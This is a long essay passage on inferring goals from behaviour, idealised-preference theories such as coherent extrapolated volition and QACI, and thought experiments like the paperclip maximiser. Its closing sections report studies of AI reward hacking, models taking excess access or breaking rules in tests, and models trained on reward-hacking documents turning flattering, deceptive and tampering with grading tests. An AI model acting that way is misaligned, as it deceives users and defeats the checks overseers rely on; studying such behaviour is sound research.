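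A more practical question is how accurate a model of mistakes has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong. They note that most methods assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, neither of which describes people well. In the experiments they review, wrong models caused large errors, but better models reduced them. This gives some hope for practical work, but it doesn't answer Mindermann and Armstrong, because the experimenters could check their results only against a reward they already knew.

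### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Observers can also ask how strongly behaviour points to any goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. For a single choice among n actions and a utility function U,

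MEG = max{β} E[log P_β(action)] − log(1/n),

where P_β is the softmax rule for U, and E averages over what the system really does. The first term measures how well U predicts the behaviour at the most favourable level of rationality. The second subtracts the score of a blind guess.

In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction scores −0.50 and a blind guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG for cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. The person who picks cake 7 times in 10 scores 0.08.

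That score is the same for all three rows of the table, because multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves MEG unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. The person would then score 0.08 for cake and −0.08 for fruit, but this still wouldn't settle whether they are seeking cake or failing to get fruit. A high MEG therefore need not show what the agent would do if it stopped making mistakes.

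MEG also depends on which variables the observer considers. If the utility function can reward the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For instance, a language model would look perfectly goal-directed towards whatever text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over the effects of actions. They treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, since the observer may have overlooked the right variable.

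Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a random reward function than from being picked at random. If a trained classifier gives the first origin a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small decision processes, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put, and high-scoring policies tended not to. They also trained versions of a language model, Llama-2-7B, with feedback on either one word-piece or every word-piece of each text. A classifier could usually distinguish the two kinds of model from their internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that training leaves a detectable trace, but calling that trace a goal requires further argument.

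Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective, because it describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system. They give the example of a mouse in a maze without cheese, where every policy scores 0. Since 0 is also the highest score available, all behaviour seems equally directed at cheese. This is a weak objection to MEG, since a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence.

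Their argument about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same difficulty. When they enlarged the target area in a simple grid, the best policy's score for the true goal fell because more policies succeeded. A narrower goal, covering only the nearest target squares, predicted the agent's behaviour better than the true goal did.

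Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. They think this suggests that networks can pursue the same goal in many ways, but acknowledge that the result may reflect a weak classifier. Xu and Rivera, who used activity instead of weights, had more success.

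A score also isn't arbitrary just because it depends on the observer's choices, since anyone can check how well each possible utility function predicts once those functions and the variables are fixed. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful in suitable settings, but recommend studying how agents behave together in realistic simulations. They concede that these simulations could go out of date as people find new uses for the agents.

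## What people would want with their own limits removed

Learning a goal from behaviour means separating what people want from the mistakes they make. Some philosophers instead imagine a person without the limits that cause those mistakes, and define what is good or right by what that person would want. These wants are called idealised preferences.

### Three philosophical accounts

In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), Roderick Firth defined a right act as one that any ideal observer would approve of. The observer knows and can vividly imagine all non-moral facts, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer's knowledge must exclude moral facts because otherwise the observer could approve of an act just because it knew the act was right, which would make the definition circular.

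Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which of a person's desires would survive if they thought about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him at age four might lose his aversion by dwelling on how seldom dogs bite. Brandt counted only facts supported by the science and public evidence of the person's time.

Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) defines a person's good as what an idealized version of that person would want the ordinary self to seek. This idealized adviser has complete information, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse, but his informed self does, and would want him to drink clear fluids. Separating the adviser from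 the person advised matters because their needs differ. The ordinary self may need a train timetable, for example, which a fully informed person would have no use for.

| Account | Limits removed | Traits left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Ignorance, weak imagination, partiality, inconsistency | Whatever else is normal in a human being |
| Brandt's informed desires | Ignorance of available facts, failure to picture them | Desires that the facts don't change, and the gaps in current science |
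| Railton's ideal adviser | Ignorance, weak imagination, bad reasoning about means | The person's own character, and the limits of the self who gets the advice |

Partiality differs from ignorance as a limit, because a mother who cares more about her own child than about strangers has made no factual error. Firth removes this preference, while Brandt and Railton keep it if she would still have it after learning the facts. They keep a taste for cruelty on the same condition. Brandt pointed out in 1955 that one of Firth's observers might approve of an act that another condemns, in which case the act is neither right nor wrong by Firth's definition.

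### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealisation to everyone at once, as a goal for a very powerful AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is B. The AI would work out the volition of humankind by asking what people would want if four things were true:

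- **They knew more.** This corrects mistakes like Fred's.
- **They thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the idea, so his volition doesn't include the murder.
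- **They had grown up farther together.** The AI should predict how people would develop in one another's company, because other people help to make them kinder.

Under further clauses, the AI is to act where these predictions converge and people's wishes agree, and to follow people's wishes about which of their desires count and how to interpret the result. Yudkowsky describes three ways a prediction can be a poor guide. Spread means that several outcomes are likely. Muddle means self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

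Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A mild, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The predicted wishes of people's distant future selves can also justify forbidding something more easily than requiring it. If there is an 80 per cent chance that those future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

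Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules before he published the essay. He came to see the procedure as a way of asking people what should replace it, and worried that requiring broad agreement would make it too hard to replace. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the task as combining the views that people across the whole species might settle on after reflection (their possible reflective equilibria) and replacing the AI's code with whatever has the most coherent support among them.

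### A goal defined by a long deliberation

Yudkowsky's essay doesn't say how to calculate a volition. He calls that step "something complicated". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to define the result precisely. Indirect normativity, according to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano's definition works in five steps:

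1. Researchers record how one person responds to many inputs. The mathematical model of the person is the simplest program that fits the recordings.
2. They write a second program that simulates a pleasant environment, with a computer far more powerful than any real one.
3. The definition places the model of the person in this environment for a very long time. The person can study ethics, run experiments and perhaps simulate colleagues.
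4. At the end, the person enters an answer, which specifies a utility function.
5. The AI's goal is to maximise that utility function, whatever it turns out to be.

Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI would estimate the outcome of the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is exact even though nobody could count them. Mathematicians can similarly estimate that about one number in 9 × 10²⁹ in that range is prime.

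Suppose it isn't sure whether the person would decide to keep a forest or build a city there. Clearing the forest now is worth 1 if the answer is the city and 0 if it is the forest. Waiting is worth 1 if the answer is the forest and 0.8 if it is the city, which people would then get later. If p is the probability that the answer is the forest, waiting is better when

p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1 − p,

which means that p is above 1/6. An AI that thinks the city four times as likely as the forest would therefore still leave the forest alone.

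This design avoids the problem of separating a person's goal from their mistakes. The model copies the mistakes too, and the person gets time to correct them. But the recordings cover ordinary life, and a program that fits them might not predict well what the person would do after two hundred years in a simulation. An AI might also be able to gain a great deal of power without being able to reason well about such an abstract definition. Christiano presents the proposal as the first precise goal that doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution.

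In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from his blog on AI control, the idealised person judges actions instead of whole worlds. The designers then don't have to settle in advance how an agent should calculate an action's consequences, a question on which causal and evidential decision theorists disagree. The deliberation has to be wise enough to understand those consequences, but it only has to be as wise as the AI, since the AI can't act on reasons it couldn't have foreseen.

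A long deliberation can also go wrong because it is so powerful. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers an unrestricted search through all possible worlds for those that pass a set of imperfect tests. Some worlds that pass every test will be terrible, yet look irresistible to anyone who inspects them. This is Goodhart's law again, with the searchers' judgement as the proxy. More computing power makes the problem worse, because a person who could inspect only ten worlds would be unlikely to find such a world.

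### Asking the same day a different question

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, replaces the simulated room with a real stretch of the past. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, give a mathematical version, which they developed at the research organisation Orthogonal. In outline:

1. A user receives a question as a computer file and stores an answer some time later, say after a day.
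2. The formula finds the question file in a model of the world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* calls the function that does this a carver. It splits the world into the file and everything else, and supplies a way to put a different file in the same place.
3. The formula inserts a new question, works out how the day would have gone, and reads the file that the user would have stored as the answer.
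4. That answer can contain notes and a further question, which the formula inserts into the same day.
5. After many rounds, the user gives a final answer that specifies the AI's goal.

The original question and answer serve to mark where and when to find the user, so their content hardly matters. The AI can't tamper with the day because it is already over. The carver is the weak point, because in most other versions of the world it will return meaningless results. The designers hope that the cases where it works will outweigh those results.

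*The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists QACI as a way to carry out Yudkowsky's proposal or a "long reflection", a period in which people would think about their values before doing anything irreversible. QACI leaves the user's limits unusually intact. A hundred years of thought would take about 36,500 one-day rounds, but the user starts each round from the same morning and never ages more than a day. Christiano's simulated person might change beyond recognition in that time, while the QACI user can change only through what the notes convey and has to read them within the day.

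In both designs, the AI's goal stays fixed. It always maximises whatever the calculation returns, and any change of values happens inside the calculation. Such an AI would have the usual reasons to protect its goal, including any error in its definition. To avoid this, Yudkowsky let his procedure rewrite or replace itself if people's volition was against it.

### Two books in two orders

Removing a person's limits can give different results depending on the order. Suppose Ana cares equally about adventure and tranquillity, and has time to read only one of two very persuasive books, one praising adventure and the other praising tranquillity. Without the limit on her time, she reads both.

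Let w be the weight she gives to adventure, which starts at 0.5. The first book she reads moves her 80 per cent of the way to its ideal. She also learns from it to see through the other side's arguments, so the second book moves her only 10 per cent of the way back.

| Order | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure, then tranquillity | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Tranquillity, then adventure | 0.10 | 0.19 |

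She has read the same pages in both cases, but she goes to sea in the first and buys a cottage in the second. More time doesn't bring the two cases together if she remains as receptive to each book as she was after the first reading. If she rereads them in turn forever, w settles between about 0.88 and 0.98 in the first case and between about 0.02 and 0.12 in the second.

An agent with a fixed utility function would not have this problem. Suppose Ana's only doubt is whether life at sea would make her happy, and she starts with even odds. One book has evidence that is four times as likely if she would be happy at sea than if she wouldn't, and the other has independent evidence that is twice as likely if she wouldn't. Whichever book she reads first, she ends up with odds of 2 to 1 that she would be happy, because 4 × ½ equals ½ × 4. Facts alone therefore can't explain the difference between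 the two Anas, so the books must have changed what she wants.

When a limit is removed from an agent with a fixed goal, its best option is at least as good as before, judged by that goal. Ana's options have no single measure, because the Ana who goes to sea values the voyage at 0.81 and the cottage at 0.19, the other Ana does the reverse, and the original Ana values them equally. Values can also change much more than this. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a large random pattern in the Game of Life will end. Learning enough could turn the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, who may have little interest in becoming chief.

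Averaging the two Anas gives 0.5, her starting value, which neither of them would accept. Yudkowsky would call this a case of high spread and leave both options open. He would also ask how Ana wants the prediction made. Before reading she has no opinion, and afterwards each version of her is glad that she read the right book first. Yudkowsky sees the same difficulty for his whole procedure, since different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different end points, each acceptable by its own standards. He leaves open whether they would converge.

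The order of his clauses could matter too. If Fred still hated Steve when he learned everything Steve had done, he might stop wishing to be free of hatred. If he lost the hatred first, the same facts might only make him sad.

### Lives that no single viewpoint can survey

Railton's adviser can easily compare milk with clear fluids, but comparing whole lives, such as a nun's and a touring musician's, is much harder because the adviser has to know what living each one is like. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel doubted that anyone could know this. A description may leave out what matters most, so the adviser might have to live both lives. But someone who remembers years on tour can't experience convent life the way a woman who has known nothing else does.

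The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. The final comparison would then depend on the adviser's character, since a restless person and a devout one will react differently to the same memory of silence. Connie Rosati argued in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that what people can appreciate depends on their character, and that no single character can appreciate every life. An adviser who changed enough to appreciate them all might no longer speak for the original person.

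Sobel also worried that an adviser with complete knowledge might think of becoming its old self again as people think of severe brain damage, and prefer death. That would be bad advice for somebody who is enjoying life and has never had such knowledge to lose.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson replied in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) that many versions of a person could share the work, as in a parliament, so that no single version has to survey every life. Somebody would still have to decide how many votes each version gets. The objection is strongest against idealisations that give a person complete information. It is weaker in Lonnie's case, because he needs only one more fact and would accept the advice as soon as he heard it. Idealisation is therefore safest over short distances, in Yudkowsky's sense, and least reliable for questions about what kind of life or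 civilisation to have.

### Why the idealised person should have authority

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked why an account of value should appeal to idealised responses rather than actual ones. People trust a thermometer more in the shade because it measures the air temperature better there, and that temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer. Trusting the responses of an informed and calm person would make sense in the same way if that person were better at detecting what is valuable. But the accounts of Firth, Brandt and Railton define value by the idealised response, so there is no independent value for the response to detect. Enoch concluded that these accounts can't justify idealisation as a way of detecting value better, and that it seemed to be a device for avoiding embarrassing results.

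Sobel answered in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) that people's attitudes should count only if they concern an option as it really is. Lonnie longs for a drink that will comfort him, and the actual milk won't. This is a good reason to correct false beliefs, but it doesn't support every clause in Yudkowsky's proposal. Telling Fred which box holds the diamond he wants is an easy case because his goal stays the same, but reducing his hatred of Steve changes the goal itself.

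The best justification for that change is that Fred already believes hatred is no reason to kill, so the idealised Fred gets his authority from the actual Fred. But a man who is content with his hatred gives no such authority, and there is no similar justification for the procedure to change him.

Yudkowsky argues that people should care about extrapolated volition because every moral argument comes from a human mind, so the procedure would take it into account. If an argument would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, the procedure would follow it. This is a reason to expect that the procedure won't overlook good arguments, but it doesn't explain why Ana, before she opens either book, should defer to a reader who has already been won over.

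### Many equally good idealisations

Writing down an exact procedure requires choices that look technical but affect the answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists several for Christiano's proposal: whose brain to model, at what age to start, what surroundings to provide and how long to wait. Whether the simulated person gets hungry also matters. Someone who never does may think more clearly and be more generous, but may also lose some of the sympathy that comes from knowing hunger.

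The essay also considers a more hopeful possibility, that one set of values stands out so clearly that nearly everyone eventually finds it. The technical choices would then affect only how long the search takes. The essay treats this as possible but too uncertain to bet the future on, and the two Anas show how a search can end at different values.

Solving the problem by ruling out bad influences requires a way to identify them. In the proposal that readers discuss in *new metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley*, a brain's rational utility function is the one it would reach by making better decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". One reader asks how anybody could tell which distortions are unrelated. To apply the rule to Ana, someone would have to decide whether the first book educated her or distorted her values, and each version of her would give a different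 answer.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that there may be many ways of idealising a person that give different results, with nothing to make one of them correct. Appealing to the person's idealised view of which is correct doesn't help, because that requires choosing an idealisation first. He concludes that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves, often in the here and now. *thoughts on defining human preferences* similarly suggests that work on AI safety may put too much emphasis on discovering preferences and too little on creating them. On this view, Ana partly decides what she really wants when she chooses which book to open, rather than being ignorant of an existing fact about it.

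Carlsmith's argument undermines a designer's hope of handing every question of value to a procedure, but the designer could still have an AI act only where many reasonable idealisations agree. Both Anas would presumably object to losing their sight, for example, whatever else they disagreed about. The more idealisations the designer includes, the fewer points they will all agree on, and someone with ordinary limits has to decide which ones are reasonable enough to include.

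## Thought experiments and fiction as evidence

Much of what people believe about unlimited agents comes from imaginary cases like Ana and her two books, the delusion box and the paperclip maximiser. The conclusions a case can support depend on which limits it removes and which it keeps.

### Four invented cases

The oldest case is in Plato's *Republic*, where a character called Glaucon proposes giving each of two men, one just and one unjust, "licence and power to do whatever he pleases", to see where their desires lead. Glaucon then tells of a shepherd with a ring that made him invisible whenever he turned its setting inwards. The shepherd gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon claims that nobody with such a ring would leave other people's property alone.

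The outcome pump in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save their mother from a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and makes it favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has a regret button and is set to rule out almost every future in which the owner presses it, but a burning beam kills the owner before they can.

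Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories. In Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which Thorstad quotes, people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the machine has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of compounds to test. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

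| Case | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of Gyges | Fear of detection | The shepherd's desires, his ordinary strength and his need for allies |
| Outcome pump | Most limits on carrying out a wish | The laws of physics, and the wish exactly as the owner entered it |
| Paperclip maximiser | Competing goals and limits on power | The laws of physics, and a goal that never changes |
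| Cancer machine | Limits on planning and on access to people's bodies, and every aim except a fast cure | The need to learn from experiments |

Removing more limits doesn't always make a case more alarming. If the cancer machine could work out a cure by thought alone, it would not need human subjects. Glaucon's story removes fewer limits than he says he wants to. Invisibility protects the shepherd from punishment, but it doesn't let him do whatever he pleases, and he could still feel guilty.

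### The cancer machine as an argument

Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, holds that a thought experiment in science is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. Writing Russell's story out in this way shows where each premise comes from:

1. The machine's only aim is to cure cancer as soon as possible. (The story)
2. It can give everyone tumours, and nobody can stop it. (The story)
3. It carries out whichever plan serves its aim best. (The story)
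4. Trials on the whole population would lead to a cure sooner than any other plan. (A claim about medical research)
5. So the machine gives everyone tumours. (From 1 to 4)
6. People will build machines with aims as narrow and powers as great as this one's. (A claim about the real world)
7. So people will build machines that do comparable harm. (From 5 and 6, if such machines also plan like this one and face similar choices)

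Russell can stipulate the first three premises because he decides what his machine is like. The fourth could be false, even though it looks like part of the story. In its favour, eight billion subjects would allow the machine to test four million compounds on 2,000 people each. However, people with several kinds of tumour would be poor subjects for testing a compound's effect on any one kind, and they would soon be too ill to run the laboratories and power stations the machine might need.

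Steps 1 to 5 refute the claim that a machine with a noble goal can't do terrible harm, since one possible exception is enough. Predicting real harm also requires the sixth premise, which the story doesn't support. Thorstad describes real cases in which systems exploited a badly stated reward. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, which was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick, turned the red brick on its end. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent one would need to receive its goals as crude instructions.

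### How an invented case can teach anything

Norton argues that whatever we learn from a thought experiment comes from its premises. One of his examples goes wrong because of a hidden premise. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of the same size, and then sends the rod towards the slot at an angle. According to special relativity, a moving object shrinks in its direction of motion, so the rod becomes shorter than the slot and passes through. Seen from the rod, however, the slot is moving and shrinks, so the rod shouldn't fit. Norton traces this contradiction, which might suggest that motion doesn't shrink objects, to the premise that the rod and the slot are parallel from both points of view. They aren't, and once we allow for the angle between them, the rod passes through from either.

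Norton reasons that since thought experiments can fail, people can rely on them only if something in their form distinguishes the good ones. Newton's thought experiment about a spinning bucket works equally well with a wooden or leather bucket. Arguments are similar, because a valid form stays valid when its subject matter changes.

Norton's main opponent, James Robert Brown, believes that a few thought experiments give direct insight into the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) explains this view with Galileo's case of a light ball tied to a heavy one. If heavier objects fell faster, the pair would fall faster than the heavy ball alone because it weighs more, but also more slowly because the light ball would hold the heavy one back. Galileo concluded, without any new data, that all objects fall at the same speed. Norton replies that the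 rod-and-slot thought experiment also seems to refute one theory and establish another, and that Brown can't explain how to tell a false insight from a true one.

Other accounts give more weight to experience or imagination. Ernst Mach thought that people draw on instinctive knowledge from past experience in thought experiments. A favourite example of his was Simon Stevin's chain, which lies over two frictionless slopes. Stevin imagines joining its ends underneath to make a loop, and everyone can see that the loop won't start turning by itself. Tamar Szabó Gendler, following Thomas Kuhn, argues that thought experiments expose gaps in our concepts and suggest how to repair them. On the most popular account, people build a mental model of the scene and watch what happens in it. Meynell (2014) similarly treats thought experiments as props for imagining fictional worlds.

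Mach's account gives little support to the cases about AI. People know what it is like to act unobserved, so their instincts about the ring may be worth something. Nobody has experience of a superintelligent machine, so instincts about one must come from experience of people or ordinary machines and could mislead. On Norton's account, the cases are as good as their premises, and the vivid details add nothing. Critics object that Norton doesn't explain where premises come from, and that people may need the story to find them. The second objection is fair in the case of Russell's story, since few people would think of the fourth premise without the story.

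The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes complained that stories about people who split like amoebas leave out the background conditions, so we don't know what to say about them. Russell's story has the same weakness, because it doesn't explain why nobody resists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that when details are missing, we should supply them rather than give up the method. Even a case that breaks a law of nature can be useful, as when physicists ask whether stars would form if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

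### Putting the limits back

An idealisation is a deliberate simplification, such as ignoring air resistance. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) explain in *Deidealization* how philosophers distinguish two kinds. In a Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem to make it manageable and intend to add the details later. In a minimalist idealisation, they leave the details out permanently because adding them wouldn't improve the explanation.

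Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that scientists can check an idealisation without a complete description of the world. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld's model included it, refined the energy levels, predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, and agreed with Bohr's model for slow electrons, even though it still treated the proton as having no internal structure. Luo and Chua also cite the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed.

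The ring passes this test fairly well. If it fails once in a thousand thefts, a thief who cares only about gain and punishment will still steal unless the punishment is about a thousand times as bad as the theft is good.

The cancer machine does worse. One death every 3.5 seconds is about nine million a year, so a cure that arrives ten years earlier prevents 90 million deaths. Suppose the machine aims to prevent these deaths but also gives some weight to avoiding causing tumours. With eight billion victims, it will reject the plan if each victim counts for more than about 1/90 of a death. The ending therefore requires either a machine that gives almost no weight to the harm it does or a far larger gain. If the plan brought a cure 1,000 years earlier, it would prevent nine billion deaths, and the machine would reject it only if each victim counted for more than one death.

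Other idealisations can't be relaxed gradually. Knuuttila and Morgan note that omitted factors may interact with those already in a model, so modellers who add them have to rebuild it. AIXI's separation from its world is an example. A chess program can search three, five or ten moves ahead, but researchers who wanted to put AIXI inside its world had to design new agents. Some of these agents treat their twins quite differently.

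### Signs of a bad idealisation

Researchers can also assume away the difficulty they set out to study. For example, they might ask how an agent could trust a successor as capable as itself, but assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. The agent would then have to be larger than its successor, so the assumption excludes the case they wanted to study. A solution that comes too easily is a warning sign of this mistake.

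A second mistake is to hide the difficulty in an undefined term. AIXI's formula does not account for actions that damage the agent's own hardware. Someone could add a term for the expected loss from such damage, but that would not solve the problem unless they also explained how to calculate it.

Trying to write a program, for a computer of any size, exposes the mistake of relying on an undefined concept. For example, a programmer might want a chess program to choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". They write the code for the board and the legal moves, with random numbers as placeholders for goodness. When they try to replace the random numbers, they discover that nobody has defined ideal goodness. Shannon's exhaustive search avoids this problem because it specifies every step.

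The outcome pump's goal passes this test, since distance from the centre of a building is easy to measure. Yudkowsky's description of a safe wish fails it, as he intends. He concludes that a device is safe only if it shares all its owner's standards of judgement, and then the owner need only say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", which leaves the whole problem in the meaning of "should". The paperclip maximiser passes only if its designers can identify paperclips in the agent's own model of the world, the difficulty that the diamond maximiser was meant to isolate.

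### Generalising from fiction

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky warns against using films and novels as starting points for discussing AI. He quotes Bostrom's observation that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning, although this may be much more likely than a human victory over an army of robots. Even a careful novelist has to choose a single future and fill in its details, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many. A story with 20 independent details, each 80 per cent likely to be right, has about a 1 per cent chance of getting them all right.

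Yudkowsky also argues that people who begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skip the step that needs the most evidence, which is justifying why they should consider that scenario at all. If it took 100 bits of evidence to make such a specific scenario likely, where each bit doubles the odds, that step would require about 98 of them, and the film provides none.

Many people treat a film as a historical case, as if its events had happened on another planet, even though few believe that it predicts the future. Yudkowsky once made this mistake with a novel. Somebody cited a Vernor Vinge character as evidence that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't increase intelligence much, and he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware.

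His own outcome pump is open to the same criticism, because he chose the explosion and gave no probabilities. Suppose that without the pump, the mother would stay inside with a probability of 99 per cent, a firefighter would carry her 50 metres away with a probability of 1 per cent, and an explosion would throw her 100 metres with a probability of one in a million. The owner can choose how many metres make a future ten times as likely to survive the resets:

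| Metres for each factor of ten | Stays inside | Firefighter | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 23% | 74% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9% | 91% |

With these numbers, a moderate setting probably saves the mother and a stronger one probably kills her. The story therefore illustrates Goodhart's law, and its ending depends on the pump's setting rather than on the gas main. In Yudkowsky's sequel, the owner forbids explosions, and the mother instead falls from a window and breaks her neck. The gas main is an incidental detail, like whether Newton's bucket is made of wood or leather, whereas the outcome of a film often depends on details its writers could easily have changed.

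Some philosophers think novels such as *1984* and *Brave New World* can also serve as thought experiments. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning, as long as readers use the novels only to identify possibilities and look elsewhere for evidence of how likely they are.

### Whether the agent is the right model

All three cases about machines involve a single system pursuing a single goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that this is the wrong model for AI in general. Economists and philosophers developed the rational agent as an idealised human decision-maker. Even without human values and weaknesses, it still plays the role of a mind, and Drexler thinks that most possible intelligent systems don't play that role.

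His alternative is a collection of services that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or predicting whether people would approve of a plan. To cure cancer, one service might propose compounds, another might predict their side effects and a third might look for faults in the trial designs, while people decided which trials to run. None of these services would need to have curing cancer as a goal.

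Drexler accepts that a single service may maximise a utility function, but regards this as a weak condition, since a system that never acts, or acts only once, satisfies it. He also argues that a group of such services needn't maximise any utility function. Its members may compete, and a client can ask one about another's advice, which isn't possible with a single agent.

This objection is strong against anyone who assumes that greater intelligence must produce a paperclip maximiser. It gives less reason for confidence, because Drexler concedes that people could combine services into an agent and that agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally. Developers have also built agents deliberately. The language models in Azarm and colleagues' tests had limited tasks, as Drexler would recommend, but they chose their own steps and occasionally took more access than they needed.

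### When a language model plays the unlimited agent

Researchers can put thought experiments to language models. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving all living people tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, with the explanation that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm.

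The answer is good evidence about what the model writes. GPT-4o can interpret a crude instruction as most people would and give the right moral reasons for refusing a terrible plan. This counts against the idea that a capable system would have to misunderstand what people mean by "cure cancer". Yudkowsky says in a note added to his essay in 2024 that he never held that idea. He argued that human values are complicated. This matters for what designers must get a machine to want, because a machine could understand those values perfectly and still not act on them.

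The answer is weak evidence about conduct. GPT-4o had no laboratory and no patients, so it gave up nothing by refusing. Thorstad's question also described the terrible plan, and recognising a bad plan is easier than avoiding one over a long series of decisions. In the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models had something to gain by breaking a rule, and some broke it.

The answer doesn't refute Russell's argument either, because Thorstad gave GPT-4o a single aim and it replied with several. A machine with several aims doesn't satisfy the first premise, so GPT-4o's refusal can't show what a machine with only one would do. The refusal is relevant to the sixth premise instead, since it suggests that at least one kind of training produces systems that don't describe themselves as having only one aim.

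A model's answer may also reflect stories about AI in its training data. In "Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking" (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about Claude, Anthropic's own model. Some documents described Claude as often exploiting flaws in its reward and others as never doing so, but none demonstrated how to do it. Models trained on the first kind became somewhat more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that graded their code. Further training removed the most serious of these behaviours.

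Cameron Tice and colleagues studied the same question in "Alignment Pretraining" (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but didn't eliminate them.

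If a model is asked to imagine itself without limits and describes taking over the world, it may be repeating what people have written about such machines. Its answer would then not be independent evidence for those stories, even if training on them had made the model more dangerous.
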